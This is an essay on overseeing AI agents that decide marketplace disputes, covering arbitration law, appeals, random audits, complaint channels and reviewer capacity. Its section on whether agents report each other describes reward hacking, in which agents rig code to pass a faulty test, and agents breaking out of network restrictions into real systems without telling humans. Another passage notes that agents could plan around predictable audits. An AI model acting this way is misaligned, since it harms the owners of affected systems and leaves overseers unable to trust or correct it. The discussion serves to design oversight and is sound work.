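A new section of California's Code of Civil Procedure, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also requires them to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) notes that most such laws take effect the following 1 January. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the FAA, which overrides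 state rules that interfere with arbitration's basic features. The statute also doesn't address bodies in which no human was ever meant to decide, since it is written for human arbitrators who might delegate.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The closest real service to agent arbitration is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, opened on 3 November 2025. It handles construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties have to opt in. They submit their documents and confirm that the AI has summarised their claims correctly. The AI then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with citations to the record, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises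 it if necessary and issues the final award. The system only recommends, so it is not an agent body as long as the human really decides.

Uptake of the AAA's AI arbitrator has been slow. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued its first award by March 2026, and Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) found that month that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to use it. However, the AAA's chief executive spoke of a flood of requests, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026).

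The advertised savings come from tests and estimates. The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Arbitrator* promises costs 35% to 45% lower and a resolution 20% to 25% faster. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. It would be more useful to know how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's proposed outcome. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* doesn't give this figure, and the parties can't work it out because they never see the draft award.

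That number matters because the human signature turns the draft into an ordinary award, which courts will review only on the narrow grounds. Courts limit their review on the assumption that a human arbitrator has thought the case through. If the arbitrator merely signed the draft, the loser has had neither a human decision nor a full review of the machine's.

The new California law may restrict the service. The AAA opposed the bill, and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* warned that an earlier version would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable". Legislators later removed several clauses, including a ban on giving AI any task that could influence a decision, but they kept the ban on delegating any part of the decision. It is up to the courts to decide whether a complete draft award counts as part of the decision.

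### Awards that software carries out

If the loser in an ordinary arbitration won't pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the award, and the loser can object at that point while still holding the money. Much of the courts' control over arbitration depends on winners needing their help.

The marketplace can enforce its ruling without a court's help. Its software took the $900 before the seller had read the ruling, so the seller has to sue, pay the costs and find a buyer who may live abroad. If the transfer ran on a blockchain, a judge usually can't undo it. The judge can order the buyer to repay the money, but that achieves little if the buyer used an anonymous account.

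Technical proposals for agent commerce are moving towards automatic outcomes. *Agent Legal Context*, a draft specification, would let software settle disputes below a disclosed threshold, such as $1,000, and require a route to a human-run process for disputes above it. The vendor sets the threshold, so one side of a likely dispute decides which cases a person can hear. The specification lists enforced, withdrawn and rejected as the final states of a dispute. A system built on it would need to add a state for rulings that a court later reverses. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding disputes and enforcing the results at machine speed. Its model is Kleros, a blockchain service in which paid jurors vote on cases, with hybrid tiers added.

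In escrow, a third party holds the disputed money until the deadline for appealing has passed or the appeal is over, so the money is still available if the court overturns the ruling. The *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol* (2026), an early proposal for a technical standard, lists escrow as a keyword. Escrow protects the seller only if people control the release. If the agents that made the ruling can also instruct the escrow account to pay, they can release the money before the court decides the appeal.

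Holding every disputed payment until the appeal window closes would be expensive. Suppose a marketplace has 35,000 disputes a week, worth $60 on average, and allows 14 days to appeal. About $4.2 million would be frozen at any time, nearly all of it in cases that nobody appeals. For small sums, the company could pay the winner at once and compensate successful appellants from a reserve fund. If 2% of decisions are appealed and a fifth of those appeals succeed, the fund would pay $8,400 a week for 140 reversals. Larger sums are safer in escrow, since a dishonest buyer could win a $20,000 refund and disappear before the appeal is heard.

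Settlement can also be reversible, as with card payments, which banks can claw back months later. The software would record the buyer's $900 as provisional, and a reversal would leave the buyer owing $900. The software should not undo later transactions, because the buyer's agent may have spent the money within a minute on services from five other sellers who did nothing wrong.

Money can't fully make up for a suspension, so a better remedy is a stay, an order that pauses the penalty until the appeal ends. If every appeal brought an automatic stay, though, fraudulent sellers would appeal to keep trading. The marketplace could grant stays automatically unless the agents report a danger to buyers. If they do, a person would have to decide within two days whether the suspension continues. A seller who gets a stay might also have to leave a deposit to cover refunds to new customers.

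### An appeal route for the marketplace

Since *Hall Street* prevents the company from widening court review under the FAA, the full review has to take place before the ruling becomes final. The terms can provide that an agent's decision is provisional and that either side may appeal to a human panel, whose decision is the award. The AAA has offered a similar optional appeal, from human arbitrators to a second panel, since 2013, covering serious errors of law and clear errors of fact. A public court could then review the panel's award on the usual narrow grounds, which are easier to defend once a person has decided the case.

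The right to appeal should belong to the owner, because the owner bears the loss. Agents can prepare the papers, but this makes appealing almost free, and if every losing agent filed automatically, the panel would receive close to 35,000 appeals a week. A fee refunded to successful appellants would discourage weak appeals, but it has to be fairly large. When the fee is a share *f* of the amount in dispute, an appeal pays on average if its chance of success exceeds *f* / (1 + *f*). A 5% fee therefore deters only appeals with less than about a 5% chance, while a 20% fee deters those below 17%. For the translation seller, 20% is $180, enough to deter someone with a good case but no savings, so the company could waive the fee for each owner's first appeal of the year. An outsider harmed by a ruling should be able to ask for permission to appeal without paying.

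The deadline should run from when the owner receives a notice that a person can understand. Otherwise the owner could lose the case because their agent failed to act. Under section 73 of the English act, a party that takes part without objecting loses the right to object later, unless it could not have found the problem with reasonable diligence. Mayer Brown warns that this rule may bar a party from objecting to its opponent's invented citations if it failed to spot them, because checking a citation takes only minutes. An agent can check thousands in that time, so a court might hold its owner to a harsher standard.

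A human panel can have a better record than most courts get from arbitration. It should receive both sides' submissions, the rules in force when the agent ruled, the exact version of the model, its instructions, the results of any searches it ran and its stated reasons. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* proposes an open standard for proving the terms of an agent's transaction afterwards, which would settle some disputes about what the parties agreed. Quebec law requires human arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, but there is little reason to extend this secrecy to agents.

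The stated reasons may not be what produced the decision, so the panel should also be able to run the case again. In the translation dispute, it might have the agents decide 20 times on the same papers. If the buyer wins 11 times and the seller nine, the original ruling was close to a coin toss and deserves no deference. The panel could also swap the parties' names or nationalities to see whether the result changes, or remove a false citation to see whether it mattered. Nobody can run these tests on a human arbitrator. Rerunning cases requires the company to keep old models available for as long as appeals are possible.

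Appeal judges usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. An agent that decides on documents has no such advantage over a person who reads the same documents. The panel should therefore decide both the facts and the law afresh, at least on the points the appellant disputes. People outside the body already decide whether the agents had power over the case.

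### Hearing every appeal or choosing among them

A full appeal takes longer than the 20 minutes needed to review a dispute, because the panel has to read both sides' arguments and write reasons. Suppose each appeal takes two hours and parties appeal 2% of decisions. The panel would then receive 700 appeals a week and need 1,400 hours to hear them, but the ten reviewers have only 300 hours. Allowing appeals as of right, in which everyone who asks gets a hearing, would require about 47 reviewers working on nothing else.

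The alternative is to let the court choose its cases. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, Lawfare, 2026) proposes this for a different problem, which is how to interpret the long and often vague documents that AI companies write about how their models should behave. Each company would set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff to interpret these documents. Users would flag a doubtful response with a button, and models could flag their own uncertainty. AI would sort the flags by whether the rules are unclear, whether principles conflict and whether the answer would affect many users. An initial screen might also require a minimum number of users to have raised the issue. People would make the final choice of cases, invite written comments from the public and publish their reasons. Developers would use those reasons to train the next model, and current models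 could consult them.

Darmon and Reed contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board issued fewer than 250 cases in five years, out of hundreds of billions of moderation decisions, and each ruling applied only to identical content in a parallel context. They also criticise the board for making only recommendations that Meta could refuse, but this is true only of its policy advice. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company. As evidence that such institutions can work faster, they cite User Rights, a newer private body set up under European law. It reviews several thousand cases a year, but the marketplace would produce that many appeals in a couple of months.

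The proposal would need changes before it could handle appeals. Its court is meant to clarify rules, and nobody's money is at stake while it deliberates. The court would also be part of the company whose model it judges. That may be acceptable for interpreting the company's own guidelines, but much less so when a seller is contesting a fine that the company collects.

### One ruling for many cases

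Precedent makes a small court useful to a large arbitration body. If the panel rules that the seller's time zone governs delivery deadlines, the agents can apply that ruling to every pending and future case about time zones. Human arbitration rarely sets precedent, because most awards are confidential and don't bind other arbitrators. English appeals on points of law provide some, which is why an appellant is more likely to get permission if the question is of general public importance.

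In a hypothetical week, 400 of the 700 appeals depend on five unsettled questions. The panel spends ten hours hearing one lead case on each question, because the ruling will decide many other cases. The agents apply the five rulings to the remaining cases, and people check 40 of the results, spending 20 minutes on each. The other 300 appeals are about facts, such as whether a file was corrupt, so no precedent can settle them. People spend 20 minutes reading each one and give the 40 most doubtful a full hearing.

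| Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Five lead cases | 50 |
| Checking 40 applications of the rulings | 13 |
| First reading of 300 factual appeals | 100 |
| Full hearings for 40 of them | 80 |
| Total | 243 |

Reviewing new and expiring rules takes another 52.5 hours, so the reviewers would have about four hours a week left for everything else. The factual appeals take up most of the time.

The agents also have to follow the ruling. A model may stretch "the seller's clock governs delivery" to cover payment deadlines, or use small differences in each new case as grounds to keep deciding as before. Before the ruling takes effect, the panel can write down the correct result for 100 past disputes, some covered by the ruling and some just outside it, and test the agents on them. Darmon and Reed cite research in which models learned to apply moral norms to very different cases from a few high-quality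 examples. That is encouraging, but agents applying a narrow commercial ruling must also recognise which cases it doesn't cover.

Software also makes it feasible to reopen old cases. Courts seldom do this when they change the law, because the work would be enormous. The marketplace could search its past decisions, find the sellers who lost because the agents used the wrong clock, and repay them from the reserve fund without taking money from buyers who relied on the earlier result. A mistaken precedent would spread as fast as a good one, so any reviewer should be able to ask a larger panel to reconsider it.

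### What selection misses

A court that selects cases for their novelty will probably hear the translation dispute, since the question is unsettled and affects many sellers. It will probably refuse an appeal from a seller whose delivery receipt the agents misread, because the case offers nothing new or useful to anyone else. Yet the agents' decision in that case is plainly wrong, and the seller has lost just as much money.

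A minimum number of complaints also works against small groups. If the threshold is 50 and only 30 sellers on the marketplace produce Braille documents, a rule that the agents misapply to all of them will never reach a person. If AI sorts the appeals, a similar model may repeat the agents' misreading and classify the case as clear, so people do the first reading in the invented week. At ten times the volume, that reading would take 1,000 hours, and the company would have to rely on AI for most of the sorting. People could then read a random sample of the appeals the AI rejected. If six out of 30 deserved a hearing, roughly a fifth of all the rejected appeals probably did too, although a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error.

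Even if courts chose perfectly which appeals to hear, they would miss the people who never file one. Some don't know that they can, and some have lost only $15 and don't think an appeal is worth their time.

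## Choosing between routine audits and complaints

When a seller loses $15 to a bad ruling and doesn't complain, the reviewers have no sign that anything went wrong. They can find the mistake only by looking for it, which leaves them less time for the sellers who did complain.

Legislatures face the same choice when they oversee government agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave the two methods the names political scientists still use. In *police-patrol* oversight, the equivalent of auditing an agent body, legislators look for misconduct on their own initiative, for example by examining a sample of an agency's work. In *fire-alarm* oversight, the equivalent of complaint-driven review, they wait for citizens and interest groups to complain.

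### Why legislators prefer to wait for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz thought the US Congress was sensible to rely on complaints, which take less effort than patrols. Critics had taken the lack of patrols as a sign of neglect. McCubbins later explained in *Abdication or Delegation?* that legislators who wait for complaints spend little time searching and know that whatever reaches them matters to a constituent. They can also claim credit for fixing it, whereas a patrol may find problems that no voter cares about. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes on the 1984 article, adds that laws often state their goals so vaguely that it is hard to tell whether an agency has violated them until somebody complains.

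Part of this argument applies to the marketplace, because a seller already knows whether a file arrived on time, while a reviewer needs 20 minutes to find out. The part about elections does not apply. McCubbins observes that legislators aren't hurt politically when scattered groups fail to speak up, because such groups rarely become an electoral force. That may be a good reason for a legislator to ignore them, but a company that wants correct rulings can't use it, because a seller who stays silent has lost as much money as one who complains.

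Relying on complaints saves the overseer work only if other people can see what the agency is doing. McCubbins attributes much of this visibility to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires American agencies to announce that they are considering an issue, take comments, and connect their decisions to the evidence. An agent body that publishes neither its proposals nor its reasons would receive few complaints, and its managers might wrongly conclude that people are satisfied.

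### What complaints miss

Complaining takes time and money, so well-organised parties do more of it. McCubbins describes how elaborate procedures with strict tests of evidence favour groups that can pay for representation. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission originally had to contract with outsiders to write its regulations and could not afford the full cost, so only groups willing to bear that cost took part. A marketplace complaint form that asks for a detailed chronology and six attachments would favour large sellers in the same way.

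People also complain about only some kinds of mistakes. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) discusses a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which clients object when an official denies them a benefit but never when the official grants one by mistake, and compares them to students, who complain about low grades but not high ones. The problem is milder in a dispute between a buyer and a seller, because either kind of error leaves somebody worse off. It is serious when the agents let a fraudulent seller off, because the seller's next victims don't yet know they have a reason to complain. And if managers judge the body by the number of complaints, the agents can lower that number by ruling for whoever complains most.

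Complaints also come late. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as a response to something going really wrong in the executive branch, usually after it has made the news. Audits review past decisions too, but they can find a repeated mistake before it has hurt enough people to cause a scandal.

Some harms never produce a complaint. Suppose a change in how a marketplace ranks listings costs each of 5,000 sellers 1% of their sales. No seller could tell that from a slow week, though together they might lose a lot. Only someone who compares sales across the whole marketplace would notice the loss.

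### Whether agents make better complainants

Complaint-driven review works when the injured party notices the harm, has the right to complain, gains more than it loses by complaining, and cannot be punished for it. In the marketplace, the injured party is a person or company, but a software agent usually deals with the body. This makes some of the conditions easier to meet and others harder.

An agent can read every ruling against its owner and compare it with the rules, which few people would do for $15. But if it runs on the same model as the governance body, it may misread the rules in the same way. It also sees only its owner's cases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. Such failures may be equally hard for any one owner's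 agent to detect.

The rules determine who can complain. Someone who files a complaint, unlike someone who appeals, is only asking people to look at something, so the company can accept complaints from anybody, including an agent whose owner won the case or a person who has never used the marketplace.

Agents mainly change the incentives to complain. They can write a complaint with almost no effort, so small losses become worth reporting. However, an agent pursues the goal its owner gave it, and one told to maximise this month's sales may treat a complaint as a distraction. It has even less reason to report a fault that benefits its owner.

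Protection from punishment is the hardest condition to secure, because the body that a seller complains about will decide the seller's next dispute and may also rank the seller's listings. It could retaliate by ruling slowly or ranking the listings lower, and the seller might never be able to prove it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. They also suggest that a supervisor keep the names of people who challenge a decision out of the public record. The marketplace can send complaints to the reviewers through a channel that the agents cannot read. To detect retaliation, software could then compare how sellers fare before and after they complain with how similar sellers fare over the same period.

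### Whether agents report each other

Two findings from 2026 suggest that overseers should not rely on an agent body's own members to report its mistakes, even though the members see them first.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to rig their code to pass, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

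An overseer who depends on reports from such agents could receive fewer of them as a fault spreads, because the agents best placed to report the fault are also the most likely to copy it.

Warnings did help in some conditions. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But a warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. Vaid planted the warnings, so these figures measure the effect of warnings, not how often agents give them unprompted.

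Models varied greatly in how often they reported a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers, in a different setting, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model. A company should therefore test the models it uses, on work like its own, before relying on them to report faults.

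The marketplace's agents may still imitate a bad ruling after people have overturned it. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheating agent. The company could remove overturned rulings from the records that agents consult and keep copies for people, though Vaid leaves it to future research whether removal stops the spread.

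The other finding comes from real operations at OpenAI, where agents under evaluation between May and July 2026 got around restrictions on their network access and broke into some systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that agents considered notifying humans in only six of 1,300 transcripts and never did so.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and those on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert reached people, but apparently nobody connected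 it with what others had seen in May. A complaint in the marketplace could fail in the same way if the reviewer who reads it doesn't know about similar ones.

Both findings concern agents that took part in the misconduct or worked alongside it. Neither covers an agent whose owner has just lost $900, which has a much better reason to complain. The findings are a reason to doubt that members of an agent body will report one another, but they are little help in predicting whether sellers' agents will report the body.

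### What a random sample can find

If the ten reviewers read every new rule, they have 150 hours a week left. In that time they can audit 450 of the week's 35,000 disputes, or 1.3%. Whether that sample is large enough depends on how common the fault is.

Suppose 1% of rulings share a fault, such as using the wrong time zone. Each randomly chosen ruling has a 99% chance of being free of it, so the chance that all 450 are free of it is 0.99 to the power of 450, or about 1%. The sample therefore has about a 99% chance of including at least one faulty ruling. If only ten rulings in the whole week are faulty, the sample has a 98.7% chance of missing each one and an 88% chance of missing all ten, so it has only a 12% chance of including at least one.

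The earlier plan for rules and appeals, however, would leave the reviewers only four and a half hours a week, enough for 13 audits.

| Faulty rulings in the week | Chance that 450 audits include one | Chance that 13 audits include one |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 99% | 12% |
| 100 | 73% | 4% |
| 35 | 36% | 1% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.04% |

For a fault of a given frequency, these odds depend almost entirely on the number of audits, not the number of disputes. If the body decided ten times as many disputes and still got 1% of them wrong, 450 audits would still have a 99% chance of including a faulty ruling. This is a great advantage over complaints, whose number grows with the number of disputes. But the odds assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they overlook half of the faulty rulings, the chance of finding one falls to about 90%.

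A clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If reviewers audit 450 rulings and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.7%. That still allows more than 230 faulty rulings a week.

Some serious faults are far rarer than that. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure, scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If serious faults occurred in the marketplace's rulings at that rate, roughly one in 35,000, there would be one such fault a week, and 450 random audits a week would include one about every 18 months. Anthropic searched a whole archive for a kind of incident it already knew about from OpenAI's disclosure, whereas sampling would probably have missed all four.

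### Using audits and complaints together

Random audits are best at finding systematic faults, which usually last longer than a week, so the reviewers don't need a 99% chance of sampling a faulty ruling every week. Auditing 100 random disputes a week takes about 33 hours. If a fault affects 1% of disputes, the audits have a 63% chance of including an affected ruling in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. By then the agents may have made about 1,050 faulty rulings, but the company can reopen them as it would after a new precedent.

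The agents must not be able to tell which rulings people will read. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. Agents could easily plan around an audit that always covers Monday's cases. The company should choose the sample after the rulings are final, using software that the agents cannot access.

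Random audits also help managers estimate how many wrong rulings go unreported, which they can't learn from complaints alone. If 2% of the audited rulings turn out to be wrong, the body probably makes about 700 wrong rulings a week. If reviewers receive only 70 valid complaints that week, about nine in ten victims aren't complaining.

Targeted audits suit rare, costly mistakes. Suppose the 500 disputes with the most at stake include all ten of the week's faulty rulings. Auditing 150 of those 500 takes 50 hours and has a 97% chance of including at least one faulty ruling, compared with 12% for three times as many audits spread across all disputes. But if the faulty rulings are in small disputes, the same 50 hours will find none of them, so reviewers should change the targets regularly and include groups of sellers who lose often but rarely complain.

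A valid complaint also helps reviewers decide where to look next. When a seller shows that the agents used the wrong clock, software can find other rulings that depended on a deadline, and a reviewer can audit 30 of them in ten hours to see how far the fault extends. Similarly, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

Adding 33 hours of random audits and 50 hours of targeted ones to the work on rules and appeals brings the total to about 379 hours a week. The company would need three more reviewers or would have to hear fewer appeals. Cutting appeals could be defensible, because a full hearing takes two hours and can correct one ruling, while six audits take the same time and any of them might reveal a fault in hundreds of rulings. But a seller who has paid a fee and waited for a hearing will not accept that as a reason for refusing one.

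### Rewards and floods

A reward can encourage complaints from people who otherwise wouldn't bother, but it will also attract guesses, since an agent can write a complaint in seconds. A deposit helps discourage guessing. Suppose a complainant puts down $10, loses it if the complaint is baseless, and gets it back plus $40 if the complaint is valid. Filing then makes money on average only when the chance of success is above 20%. As with appeal fees, the company could waive the deposit for an owner's first few complaints.

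An owner with two accounts could also exploit the rewards by staging disputes between them until the agents made a mistake, then reporting it. To prevent this, the company can tie the reward to the number of unrelated owners the fault affected. It should pay only the first person to report each fault, but refund everyone who lost money because of it.

Even without rewards, automatic complaints could overwhelm the reviewers, just as automatic appeals could. At two minutes each, 35,000 complaints a week would take almost 1,170 hours to review. One failure that Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. A seller who expects one damaging complaint could also have agents file thousands of trivial ones to hide it.

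Too many alarms can lead overseers to ignore them. Cameron and Gordon describe a model of appeal courts in which a judge on a panel can alert a higher court by dissenting. If the judge's views are too extreme, the judge dissents so often that the higher court starts to ignore the dissents, including the ones it would have wanted to act on.

A cap on open complaints stops a single party from flooding the system. The marketplace might allow each owner three open complaints at a time and close one of those slots for 30 days after a baseless complaint. As with fines, the software has to count by owner. The cap does not prevent a general surge, since 10,000 sellers with three complaints each could still file 30,000. Software can reduce a surge by treating all complaints about the same rule or the same kind of mistake as one item. If too many items remain, reviewers should read a random selection,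 because reading them in order of arrival would favour the fastest agents.

Complaints that reviewers can check quickly deserve priority. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections, voters learn from a challenger's alarm about an incumbent only if they can verify it with almost no effort. A marketplace could similarly require each complaint to identify the rule, the ruling and the piece of evidence that the agents misread. A reviewer might settle such a complaint in two minutes instead of 20, and software can reject any that cite a nonexistent document.

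This requirement again favours owners with better agents, because those agents will produce better citations. The company should set aside some review time each week for complaints that people write themselves, without a form. It will have to check that a person wrote them, or agents will soon fill that queue too.

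## Matching the body's output to human review capacity

The marketplace's ten reviewers together have 300 hours a week, but reviewing rules, renewing them, hearing appeals and auditing rulings would take about 379. The review load, *V* × *L*, must not exceed the review capacity, *C*, where *V* is the number of items that need human review in a week, *L* is the hours a person needs to review one of them properly, and *C* is the hours available.

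Reviewing every dispute in full would break this constraint. At 20 minutes each, 35,000 disputes would take about 11,700 hours a week and require 389 reviewers. A manager could still satisfy the constraint by reducing *L*. If the ten reviewers spread their 300 hours evenly over all the disputes, each dispute would get 31 seconds, but the company's records would still show a human review for every ruling.

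### Giving reviewers less time per item

The best evidence on how less time affects reviewers' decisions comes from the US Patent Office. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications that examiners had decided by July 2012. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, and the office cuts the time it allows them by 10% to 15% with each promotion. For applications on artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman compared how often each examiner granted patents at different pay grades over their career.

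Once their time allowance had roughly halved, the same examiners granted patents 9 to 19 percentage points more often, depending on the statistical method. They also appeared to search less for earlier inventions, and they made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The patents they granted after these promotions seem to have been weaker, since owners were less likely to renew them and later patents cited them less.

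Promotion changes more than the time allowance. Senior examiners have more experience, and at the top grade nobody has to approve their decisions. But grant rates also rose at the lower grades, where supervision stays the same, and they jumped at promotions instead of climbing steadily with years of service. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical field, so better applications probably don't explain the higher grant rates. The inference from more grants to more mistakes is weaker, because it assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

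A patent examiner who cannot give a reason for rejecting an application must grant it, so running out of time favours approval. The same is true of a veto over agents' rules, because a rule takes effect unless a reviewer blocks it. If rules need ratification instead, a hurried reviewer can leave a rule waiting, so the effect might be smaller. The size of the effect in patent examination doesn't carry over to disputes that take 20 minutes to review, and tiredness and habit can weaken a review even when there is enough time. Still, the company should reduce the 20 minutes only if a test shows that reviewers catch as many errors in less time.

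### Why queues grow before reviewers are fully busy

A load slightly below capacity also causes trouble, because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer with a free hour on Monday can't save it for Thursday, when six urgent cases come in at once.

Suppose one reviewer decides sellers' requests to pause a suspension. The requests arrive at random and take an hour each on average, though some take much longer. In the simplest queueing model, if the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, sellers wait an average of *u* / (1 − *u*) hours for a review to start. The table also gives the waits when ten reviewers share one queue.

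| Share of time busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | Under a minute |
| 80% | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 hours | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 19 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99% | 99 hours | 9 hours 40 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's load from 90% to 99% of capacity gets a tenth more work done but makes the wait 11 times longer. At 30 working hours a week, a 99-hour wait lasts more than three weeks. Waits are much shorter when reviewers share a queue, but they still rise steeply as the reviewers approach full capacity. Real waits would probably be longer, because one fault in the agents can produce hundreds of appeals on the same day.

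The earlier plan for rules and appeals filled 295.5 of the 300 hours available each week, or 98.5%. With audits added, the backlog grows by 79 hours every week. After ten weeks it would be 790 hours. Reviewers clear 300 hours of work a week, so a new item would then wait more than two and a half weeks.

Spare time also determines how fast reviewers recover from a surge. If a wave of fraud brings 150 extra hours of appeals, reviewers who are normally 80% busy have 60 spare hours a week and catch up in two and a half weeks. At 95%, they have 15 spare hours and need ten weeks. Planning to fill about 85% of their time is safer, although managers will want to give idle reviewers more to do. Audits are good work for quiet hours because they can wait a week, as long as a busy month doesn't cancel them.

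### When load grows faster than staff

So far the load has stayed the same from week to week. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers a load that grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant number of hours, as it would if an institution hired the same number of people every year. The load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin.

If review capacity grows by a fixed number of hours each year, its percentage growth falls towards zero, while the load keeps growing by the same percentage. Eventually the load grows faster than capacity every year and catches up with it. In this example, the reviewers start with 150 hours of work, the load grows by 30% a year, and the company hires one more reviewer each year.

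| Year | Review load (hours a week) | Review capacity (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 195 | 330 |
| 2 | 254 | 360 |
| 3 | 330 | 390 |
| 4 | 428 | 420 |

Suppose the company hires nobody, so capacity stays at *s* times the initial load while the load grows at rate *g* per year. The load reaches capacity when (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *s*, so *t* = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*). Doubling capacity doubles *s* and adds ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% growth that is 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load multiplies *s* by 20 and adds ln 20 / ln 1.3, or 11.4 years, but the load still eventually reaches capacity.

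Reducing the growth rate helps more. Cutting it from 30% to 15% a year multiplies the remaining time by about 1.9, and stopping growth removes the deadline. The company could also keep up by increasing its number of reviewers by 30% a year, but that would take it from ten reviewers to 138 in a decade.

Naito presents the model as theoretical and has not calibrated it against any institution, so the years it gives follow from assumed growth rates and are not forecasts. The model also covers only institutions where anyone may submit work, so it applies to only part of an agent body's output. It fits disputes, which increase as more people trade, but not rules, because the company runs the body that writes them and can limit how many it submits.

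Assuming smooth growth also understates how suddenly some AI-written work can increase. Naito cites patent filings in Japan, which reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's figure. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A company that doubles the number of agents writing rules could see a similar jump overnight, well before it could hire more reviewers.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

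The archive arXiv, where researchers post papers that have usually not yet been peer reviewed, has tried limiting submissions, which volunteer moderators check. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that before AI there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it.

Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, an average of about 10% a year. They then nearly doubled to 40,363 by September 2026, or about 40% a year. Doubling the number of moderators would keep up with submissions for seven or eight years at the earlier rate, but for only two at the later one.

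From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small share of authors took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with poor papers (Gault, 2026). As a result, better papers could wait days or weeks. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

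Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Part of the increase came from October's extra day. The daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with the nearly 3% that the recent trend would have produced. One month is too short to tell whether the author cap slowed growth, and nobody knows how many submissions October would have had without it.

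There are good reasons to expect the cap to have a limited effect on the monthly total. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Anyone who already posted fewer than two papers a month is unaffected, and new submitters can keep arriving. Naito lists limits on each submitter among the measures that reduce growth, but they do so only if the number of submitters is fairly steady. The cap could still have achieved its other aim of sharing moderators' time more fairly, which the monthly total doesn't measure.

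The marketplace company is in a stronger position than arXiv because it can cap the total number of rules the body produces. It should cap the total instead of the number per agent, since a body could get around a limit of two rules per agent by starting more agents.

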